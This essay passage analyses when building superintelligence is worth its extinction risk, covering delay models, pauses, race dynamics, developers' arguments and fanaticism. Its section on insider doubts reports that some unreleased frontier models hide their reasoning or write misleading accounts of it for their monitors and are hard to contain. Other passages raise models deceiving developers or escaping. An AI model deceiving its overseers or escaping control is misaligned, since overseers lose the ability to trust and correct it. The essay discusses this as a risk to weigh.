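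Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but effective. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't reduce the risk. The longest delay in this version of the model is 58 years, for a launch whose risk starts at 99% and falls by a thousandth a year.

These dates also depend heavily on other assumptions. With a 50% initial risk and 1% progress a year, discounting future years at 3% increases the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. The risk remaining at launch depends mostly on the speed of safety research. When Bostrom combines discounting, a better life after success and diminishing marginal utility, the launch risk is about 18% to 22% if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, whether the initial risk was 20% or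 99%. If research removes half each year, the launch risk is about 4%.

### How many people die while waiting

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the near future. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive are decades from the ages at which death becomes likely.

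This matters most for short delays. At the actual death rate, waiting a year in the first example gives each person an 81.3% chance of seeing a success, compared with 80% for launching immediately. The best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years, even after accounting for the death rate rising as today's population ages. The simple model therefore overstates the loss from waiting over the next few years by a factor of about three.

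On the same figures, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the risk by roughly eight points. The threshold is actually somewhat lower, because some of those 620 million people would have died anyway if an earlier launch had caused extinction.

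An average also hides conflicting interests over when to launch. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years left to live should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that success is supposed to bring, and loses almost nothing by waiting until middle age. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch. He adds that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should launch sooner than his other calculations suggest.

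### Hurrying to build, then pausing to test

Researchers can learn only so much about the safety of a system that does not exist yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. In the first, before anyone can build a superintelligence, he assumes safety work removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year. In the second, once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, so he assumes they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that.

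With those rates, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and pause before deploying it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system would normally arrive in five years and carry a 20% risk today, it is best to get it immediately, if possible, and then study it for 1.3 years.

The lengths of these pauses come almost directly from the assumptions. Most of the best pauses in his main table last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, and he assumes that safety progress slows at exactly those points. If the productive period lasted five years, the best pause would often last about five years too. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at deployment. If a system could escape or be stolen while researchers were still studying it, hurrying to build it would be more dangerous than the model implies.

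Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. A system with a 20% risk would pass four tests in five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures would show that a system is very dangerous. Decision-makers then need a policy that depends on the results, such as launching after enough passes, instead of a launch date set in advance. In his eight scenarios, testing adds between 0.06% and 3.6% to the expected value of the future. He calls these tests infrequent and insensitive, so better ones could add more, provided that developers are willing to act on bad results.

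### What delay can teach

Jones's original models have no option to wait for a safer AI. Houlden added one, using an AI that raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which a six-month pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increased welfare only if the value of extra consumption fell fairly slowly as people consumed more, and either people discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. The pause raised the value of the future by at most 3.3%, and lowered it by around 0.4% in the unfavourable cases.

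Houlden then looked for the best pause length, and at first found that pausing was worthwhile only if safety progress was fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found a local optimum instead of the global one. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original table missed. His first result understated the case for pausing, so it isn't good evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

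Delay can also show whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can adopt a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. In the model, there is a 20% chance that the technology will at some point turn out to be harmful, in which case half of the sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years.

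In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. In their numerical example, where the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower for the better technology because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of their value. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this result only for cases where the potential damage is large.

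They consider disasters such as mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks, which cost between one and five times a sector's output. Extinction would strengthen the case for delay, because no sector could switch back. Their weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only through use. Suppose that in each period a technology brings one unit of benefit but also does four units of damage if it is harmful, and that the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. If people had to commit for both periods, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If a period of full use would reveal the harm and they could then stop, they should adopt it at any chance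 up to 39%. Gans would therefore speed up adoption, even for some technologies whose expected harm at first exceeds their expected benefit.

This works for harms that people can reverse, such as a chatbot that misleads schoolchildren, and Gans concentrates on harms of roughly that kind. It doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Together, the two models support using reversible tools early and delaying systems that nobody could switch off, although some harms from ordinary AI will also be hard to undo.

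### How a pause could backfire

In the timing models, humanity can simply choose the launch date. In practice, someone has to bring about the delay, and Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Several of them involve evasion. Research might move to less scrupulous countries, continue in secret or carry on in military programmes that are exempt from the rules. Governments might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, and the campaign might persuade them that AI is strategically valuable. Scher and colleagues propose verification in response. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make, so inspectors could track them. Under their draft agreement, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement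 would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those that use more than 10<sup>22</sup>.

This is a good answer while advanced AI still depends on large numbers of scarce chips. Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of hardware could eventually make monitoring impossible, and they estimate the United States would gain only about six months if it paused alone.

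Bostrom also worries that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead all at once when the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs, which should make the leap smaller. They still expect models trained within the limits to become more capable.

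A temporary pause might also become permanent, or the system that enforces it might grow into a tyranny. Bostrom suggests that leaders might keep delaying the launch, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. They will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next. A fixed date such as 2040 makes repeated delay harder, though leaders can extend the deadline. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of tyranny but think the present course creates more.

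A pause can be worthwhile even for someone who cares mainly about future generations and sees a modest chance of it becoming a permanent ban. Suppose that a permanent ban would lose 99% of the value of the future, and that a pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. A pause that lowered extinction risk from 20% to below about 16% would still be worthwhile.

The remaining dangers are mostly political and economic. A pause that came too early might look pointless and use up support that a later one would need. If nobody heeded the warnings and no disaster followed, people might ignore later warnings. Regulation might produce paperwork instead of safety, a recession might make people more hostile to one another, and some campaigners might turn violent. AI companies might respond by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer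 to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce.

These are reasons to plan a pause carefully and, where possible, to tie it to evidence about particular systems. Bostrom expects even failed campaigns to have some good side effects, such as more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for any item on his list, so the list cannot show that pausing is more dangerous than carrying on. Governments can also reverse a failed pause, unlike a launch that kills everyone.

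Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so it would be far shorter than most of the delays in his first table.

### Building tools instead

People can still use AI while they wait for a safe superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for stopping short of machines that can replace people. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and very high capability, so he would forbid systems that have all three and allow most others. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, can be far better than any human at that task without being able to run a company or resist being switched off.

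In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre claims that such tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Biologists and chemists with powerful software could speed up medicine, and engineers could join several limited systems into one that people can supervise. He does not think tools are harmless, since criminals could use them to make weapons and companies could use them to manipulate customers. He compares the difference between tools and autonomous AI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. In *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements*, a later Future of Life Institute podcast, he also calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

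In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more specific design, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. Scientists could use the system to speed up research, including research on AI safety, and developers could use it to check the actions of other AI systems and block dangerous ones.

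The main difficulty is that people with goals can still use a system that has none. A user could create an agent by repeatedly asking the system for the best next step and carrying out the answer, or by writing a simple program to do this. Customers also like agents because they finish a job without constant supervision. So Bengio's design could remove one source of danger, but it would need the sort of access controls that Aguirre wants.

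The case for going further is that the greatest benefits may require a huge amount of first-rate scientific work. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a data center" that fits a century of scientific progress into a decade. Aguirre answers that the world already has millions of human geniuses whom AI can help, but he admits that curing all diseases would then take longer and calls this "a real cost". If tools made science five times faster instead of ten, the same century of progress would take 20 years. At today's death rate, more than 600 million people would die in the extra decade.

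Aguirre also argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if people wait until it is safe. That depends on how long they wait. More than nine in ten people now alive would survive a ten-year wait, but most of today's adults would die during a 50-year wait.

Tools that lengthened lives would have the same effect as ordinary medical progress. They would greatly weaken the case for a superintelligence that added only 20 years, but barely weaken the case for one that brought 1,400. Tools that created wealth would weaken the case for a superintelligence whose main benefit was wealth. If such tools raised ordinary growth from 2% to 5% a year in Jones's second model, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would fall from 7.1% to 4.1%.

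Tools and waiting work best together, even when the prize is 1,400 years of life, because better medicine means fewer people die during a delay. If tools halved the death rate in Bostrom's model, the best delay for a launch with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress would grow from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify waiting for decades. He doubts that systems short of superintelligence would bring them quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. However, a superintelligence's treatments might need the same trials, and in his models the death rate falls immediately after a successful launch.

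### The benefits so far

Two results from the autumn of 2026 offer some evidence about what AI can do for medicine without superintelligence. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company's announcement, calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if the trial goes well. AI has helped find a promising drug, but the drug still needs years of testing in patients, which would also delay a drug designed by a more powerful system.

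On 22 October Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These are large gains from a system that can leave every treatment decision to a doctor, which is the kind of benefit Aguirre expects from tools. But simulated cases cannot show how much longer real patients would live, and a correct diagnosis helps little when no treatment exists.

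The economic gains are harder to find. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Some of that growth would have happened without AI. But even if AI had caused all of it, and everyone could consume 2.1% more forever, the gain would justify a risk of only about a third of 1% under Jones's formula with γ = 2.

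The benefits that AI has demonstrably delivered are still small compared with the dangers that many experts expect from superintelligence. A 1% risk of extinction shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about five months, and neither an unapproved drug for one disease nor better scores on simulated cases has yet given the average person anything close to that. Defenders of further development can reply that existing systems have only begun to spread through hospitals and businesses, and that new technologies often take time to raise productivity. That is plausible, but any gains still to come from existing systems would arrive even if nobody built a more dangerous one. Those gains make stopping at current systems more attractive, so a superintelligence would have to add more to justify its risk. The strongest remaining argument for building one is that it might bring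 benefits that no present system has come close to providing, above all a cure for ageing.

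## Does a developer need a large upside if rivals will build it anyway?

For a company whose competitors would carry on without it, the baseline is a world in which somebody else builds the superintelligence. This leads to an argument that doesn't depend on cures or wealth:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. A catastrophe is less likely if we take part than if we leave the work to others.
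3. So we are justified in taking part, even if we bring no other benefit.

Suppose rivals alone would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful developer would lower it to 18% by entering the race. Entering is the better choice whether success would give people 1,400 years of life or leave them no better off than now, because the rivals' success would have the same result. But if the developer speeds up the race and the risk rises to 22%, entering is justified only if it brings a benefit that makes up for the extra danger.

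If rivals would also deliver a cure for ageing, a developer who joins them can count only what it adds, such as an earlier cure. About 0.8% of people die each year, so even if success brought very long lives, the developer would have to bring it forward by about three years to make up for adding two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. For someone who counts future generations in full, no realistic speed-up would be enough.

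### If rivals might hold back

The first premise is rarely certain. Suppose that humanity would be safe if nobody built the system, that rivals acting alone would bring a 20% risk if they built it, and that it will definitely exist, with an 18% risk, if the careful company enters. The upside ratio the company needs then depends on how likely the rivals are to go ahead without it:

| Chance that rivals would build it anyway | Upside ratio the entrant needs |
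|---|---|
| 100% | Any |
| 95% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.19 |
| 0% | 1.22 |

If there is a 90% chance that rivals will build it anyway, staying out leaves an 18% risk of catastrophe (90% of 20%), the same as entering. If the chance is 70%, success must be 15% better than the baseline to justify entering, which is most of the upside the company would need if it were the only possible builder. The argument therefore removes the need for an upside only if the company is nearly certain that others would go ahead.

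### What the developers say

Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character it wants its model Claude to have. The document calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) supports this bet by arguing that safety researchers need frontier models to study, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. The company admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous systems. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but prioritized safety research over releasing it, and released it later, when it was less far ahead of other public models.

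Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the first premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable" because other companies would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would keep going even if every democracy stopped. In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that even a slight slowdown would mean going against many trillions of dollars of capital.

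OpenAI began with similar reasoning. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through Musk's later lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In its 2018 charter, the company wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the outcome, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive without him.

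Amodei also appeals to a large upside. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he says that the risks are the only thing between us and "a fundamentally positive future", and that most people underestimate how radical the benefits could be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of such benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

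Those two losses belong to different cases. If others will build the AI, people will get the cures anyway, unless the others fail or keep the cures to themselves. If nobody else will build it, the company is responsible for both the cures and the whole risk. A developer who is unsure can weight each case by its probability, as in the table, but cannot count both in full.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. "Undesirable" implies that he would want to go ahead even if everyone could stop, and that position depends on the upside. He also rejects the comparison with dice that have a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that careful developers can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone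 does their job, but hardly argues for it. This matters because Amodei's case for continuing depends on how small the risk can become.

### How sound reasoning can leave everyone worse off

Developers who act on the premise that rivals will build potentially catastrophic AI anyway help to make it true. Altman wanted OpenAI to be an alternative to Google, and the team that led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI went on to found Anthropic. By 2023, Aaronson's friends were asking him whether OpenAI had baited Google into the race they had all hoped to avoid. Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, answered that his job was to make its products safer. That is a good defence of his job, but it doesn't defend the company's existence, as his friends had asked him to do.

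Suppose three companies would each stay out if the other two did. Each expects the others to build, so all three build, which makes their expectations correct. No single company could have prevented this by withdrawing, but all three together could have.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed.

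If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and skill varies over the same range as safety, then each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of

*s* = 1 / (*n* × *e*)

up to a maximum of 1. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Two such teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk at all. But neither can gain by becoming more careful alone, because it would lose the race too often. A third team raises the risk to 67%, and five teams raise it to 80%. With *e* = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

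The risk can rise when teams know more about one another's skill. If everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake it. For two teams with *e* = 1, the average risk is then 67% instead of 50%.

This formula applies to states as well as companies, so it bears on Amodei's position on China. He wants democracies to deny chips to authoritarian countries and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In the model, a longer lead does make development safer. But he also holds that authoritarian states must not win the race, and the more each side fears the other's success, the more risk both will take to prevent it. That fear may be justified, since a permanent world tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, but it still makes an accident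 more likely.

The model leaves out some factors that favour a careful entrant. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, though a more reliable AI may also sell better, and that a team cannot share its safety methods with rivals. It also assumes that every team has the same attitude to risk, so it cannot show what happens when one unusually cautious team joins.

Developers could also make their promises depend on one another. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to success before OpenAI does. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of frontier AI, modelled on the rules for aircraft, and in September he proposed that companies in democracies agree limits on the pace of progress, with government support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Altman and Musk both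 responded favourably, and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

Until rules bind it, a company gives up little by publicly supporting a slower pace, and none of this commits China to slowing down. Still, if the leading developers would all accept limits, any one of them has a harder time claiming that the others would go just as fast without it. A company can reasonably develop potentially catastrophic AI while it campaigns for such limits, but its excuse for racing weakens as the limits become more achievable.

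### Does a careful company lower the risk?

Amodei's main evidence for the second premise is what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

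The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei gives no estimate of how much risk it has removed or how much Anthropic has added by competing. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, the software designer Andy Matuschak objected that the statement left out how Anthropic would affect other developers and the strong incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to speed up. Amodei has since partly answered the first objection, but the second has become more pressing. Karpf writes that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public.

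People inside a company may find it hard to tell whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or raises it to 22%. They can't observe the world in which the company never existed, and a bias of a few percentage points would be enough to reverse their conclusion. Häggström warns that high intelligence is "no reliable vaccine against motivated reasoning", and suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does.

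Even unbiased founders could get this wrong as a group. Suppose that ten groups are considering entering, and that each would raise the risk by one percentage point. Each estimates its own effect honestly, but with a typical error of two points in either direction. Each has about a 31% chance of concluding that it would make the world safer. On average three enter, and the chance that all ten stay out is less than 3%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one group can act alone, the most optimistic tend to decide for everyone. A founder who knows this should enter only if the estimated reduction in risk is well above zero, or if people with nothing to gain agree that entering would reduce the risk.

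The same caution applies to employees. An engineer who turns down a job changes the outcome only by the difference between their work and that of the person hired instead. This makes it easier to excuse taking a job that speeds up AI, but it also reduces the credit for taking a safety job. A safety researcher adds little by joining if an equally good candidate would have taken the job.

### Doubts inside the companies

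*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees who understand the consequences of releasing these models told Axios they fear executives will put profit before safety.

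An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

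The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. But if the sources are right, both premises are weaker for a leading company. Careful developers lower the risk only if their care works on the models they build. A leading company also can't say that a rival would have built the same model today, only that one might build it some months later. Those months are valuable if researchers can use them to learn how to control such systems.

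Both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. The public would then lose some of the benefits, though the companies could pass on part of them through products for science and business. It would still face the danger that a model deceives its developers or escapes. Such a model is therefore harder to justify by its upside, and its developer must rely more on the claim that building it makes everyone safer. Anthropic has said that if AI safety proved unsolvable, its role would be to provide the evidence and sound the alarm, and Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Neither statement specifies what evidence would be enough.

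### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Even if both premises are true and taking part lowers the risk, taking part may still be wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

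Derek Parfit raised a different problem in *Reasons and Persons*. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Both still act wrongly, because together they kill him. By the same reasoning, several companies that each built a lethal AI could not excuse themselves on the grounds that the others had built one too.

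Parfit's example counts against a developer who makes no difference to the outcome. Anthropic claims to improve the outcome, so its position is closer to George's. Askell and Carlsmith also decline to use the rivals as an excuse. They believe a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but they still accept "full responsibility" for the company's actions.

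How much this responsibility matters depends on where the remaining risk comes from. Suppose the careful entrant lowers the total risk from 20% to 18% by removing seven percentage points of risk from its rivals and adding five from its own systems. Someone who counts all deaths equally will approve of its entry, but someone who gives the deaths a company causes more than 1.4 times the weight of those it fails to prevent will want it to stay out.

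Many people give killing far more weight than that, since few would kill one person to save two. But imposing a risk is less serious than killing on purpose. Most of us accept ambulances speeding to save their patients, even though this endangers some pedestrians. Still, even if a company's own share of the risk counts only double, entry is equivalent to raising the total risk from 20% to 23%. The company would then need to make success about 4% more valuable than its rivals would have made it.

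## Is a large enough upside always sufficient?

Under the simple break-even formula, the required upside ratio is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at a 90% risk of extinction, 1,000 at 99.9% and a million at 99.9999%. The ratio is finite for every risk short of certain extinction. So if there is no limit to how valuable success can be, a large enough upside would justify any gamble that leaves humanity a chance, even one with a one-in-a-million chance of utopia.

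Bostrom's estimate of how many digital minds could live is about 10<sup>16</sup> times his estimate for biological humans. Suppose someone counts all these lives equally and believes that only a superintelligence could make the digital ones possible. To maximize expected value, they should accept almost certain extinction for a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of success.

Enormous losses have the same effect. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million risk from a new model by 10<sup>16</sup>, Bostrom's conservative figure for the people who could still live on Earth, and gets ten billion expected deaths. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than one in 10<sup>30</sup> of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these figures literally could never cross one.

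### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger raises his offer. If Pascal gives the promise one chance in ten quadrillion of being true, an offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life is worth an expected 100 days, and he should hand over the wallet.

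In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a mugger tries to talk Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising ever larger rewards. Larger promises are usually less believable, but this protects Pascal only if his trust falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. A developer who answers each new warning by promising greater benefits is using the mugger's method, because the promises add no evidence that the system is safe.

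Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, some larger good is better to have with that probability than the modest good is to have for certain. In the paper's main example, you have $2,000 to give away. One charity would certainly save a life by handing out malaria bednets. Another researches an exotic form of matter that has a tiny chance of supporting infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic gives to the researchers, even if their chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

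If the modest good is the baseline and the probability is humanity's chance of surviving a launch, fanaticism is the claim that a large enough upside justifies launching at every level of risk. A person can reject fanaticism and still think that a large upside justifies a 10% or even 50% risk, because the chance of success is then far from tiny.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices can lead to fanaticism. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and you keep accepting as each new swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that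 has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that every swap is worth making, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical. They call a theory timid if it implies that some swap is not worth making, however much larger the prize. The only other option is to accept that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first. Someone who accepted this might make all 50,000 swaps and then pay to get the first ticket back.

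A developer could offer humanity a similar series of designs, each ten times as beneficial as the one before and 0.1% less likely to leave anyone alive. After 693 steps, the chance of survival would be just under half, and after 6,905, it would be below one in a thousand.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to our horror at it, since people reason badly about small probabilities. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance, and many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a good reason to distrust our instincts about a one-in-a-million chance of utopia, and an equally good reason to distrust anyone who feels comfortable with a 1% chance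 of extinction.

Wilkinson also considers the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and will never repeat a long-shot gamble often enough to win it. He replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that countless people make separate choices, so enough long shots will pay off eventually. That may be true of gifts to charity, but it is a weak defence of gambles with extinction, because the first loss would end everyone else's gambles too.

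Recklessness has other drawbacks. One gamble yields 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless person should therefore prefer the gamble to any result it could yield, and should give up whatever result they get, however good, for another turn.

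Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on very weak assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. For example, they would have to prefer a superintelligence with a one-in-a-trillion chance of making happy life last forever to a certain cure for every disease.

### A ceiling on value

People who want to avoid fanaticism can deny that value grows without limit. If nothing can be worth more than twice the baseline, the upside ratio cannot exceed 2, so the break-even risk of extinction cannot exceed 1 − 1/2, or 50%, whatever the AI might bring. In general, the highest acceptable risk is the gap between the baseline and the maximum, as a share of the maximum. If life without AI would already be 90% as good as it could be, the limit is 10%. Jones's model caps value in this way, which is why even infinite wealth often does not justify a modest risk in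 it.

If the catastrophe could be worse than extinction, the maximum acceptable risk is even lower. If the best outcome is still capped at twice the value of the baseline, and the catastrophe is five times as bad as the baseline is good, the maximum is one in seven.

A limit on how good one person's life can be is fairly plausible. Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become tedious, and someone who agreed might see little difference between living a million years and a billion. A limit on the value of helping more people is much less plausible, since saving a stranger's life seems just as important when a million others are already safe.

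A ceiling on the total value of the world also makes our choices depend on events that have nothing to do with us. Suppose that a world with *x* units of good counts for *x*/(1 + *x*), which never exceeds 1. The baseline has one unit, a successful AI would raise that to nine, and extinction would leave none. These outcomes count for 0.5, 0.9 and 0, so the break-even risk of extinction is 44%. Now suppose that astronomers discover a distant galaxy whose inhabitants enjoy nine units of good whatever we do. The totals become 10, 18 and 9, and the break-even risk rises to 81%.

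If value has a ceiling, whether to launch a superintelligence today could depend on what happens in distant galaxies or on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Beckstead and Thomas object to the dependence on distant galaxies, and Wilkinson makes the same objection about the past.

A ceiling on value can also make people absurdly cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life come very close to the maximum. Then a coin toss for ten billion happy years or an hour of misery is better than a coin toss for 10<sup>80</sup> happy years or an hour and one second of misery.

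Beckstead and Thomas find it even harder to believe in a limit on how bad things can be, since another year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there has already been so much. But if there is a limit on how good outcomes can be and none on how bad they can be, a tiny risk can outweigh any possible benefit. For example, if success can be worth at most twice the baseline, a one-in-a-million chance of a future a million times as bad as the baseline is good would be enough to rule out any AI.

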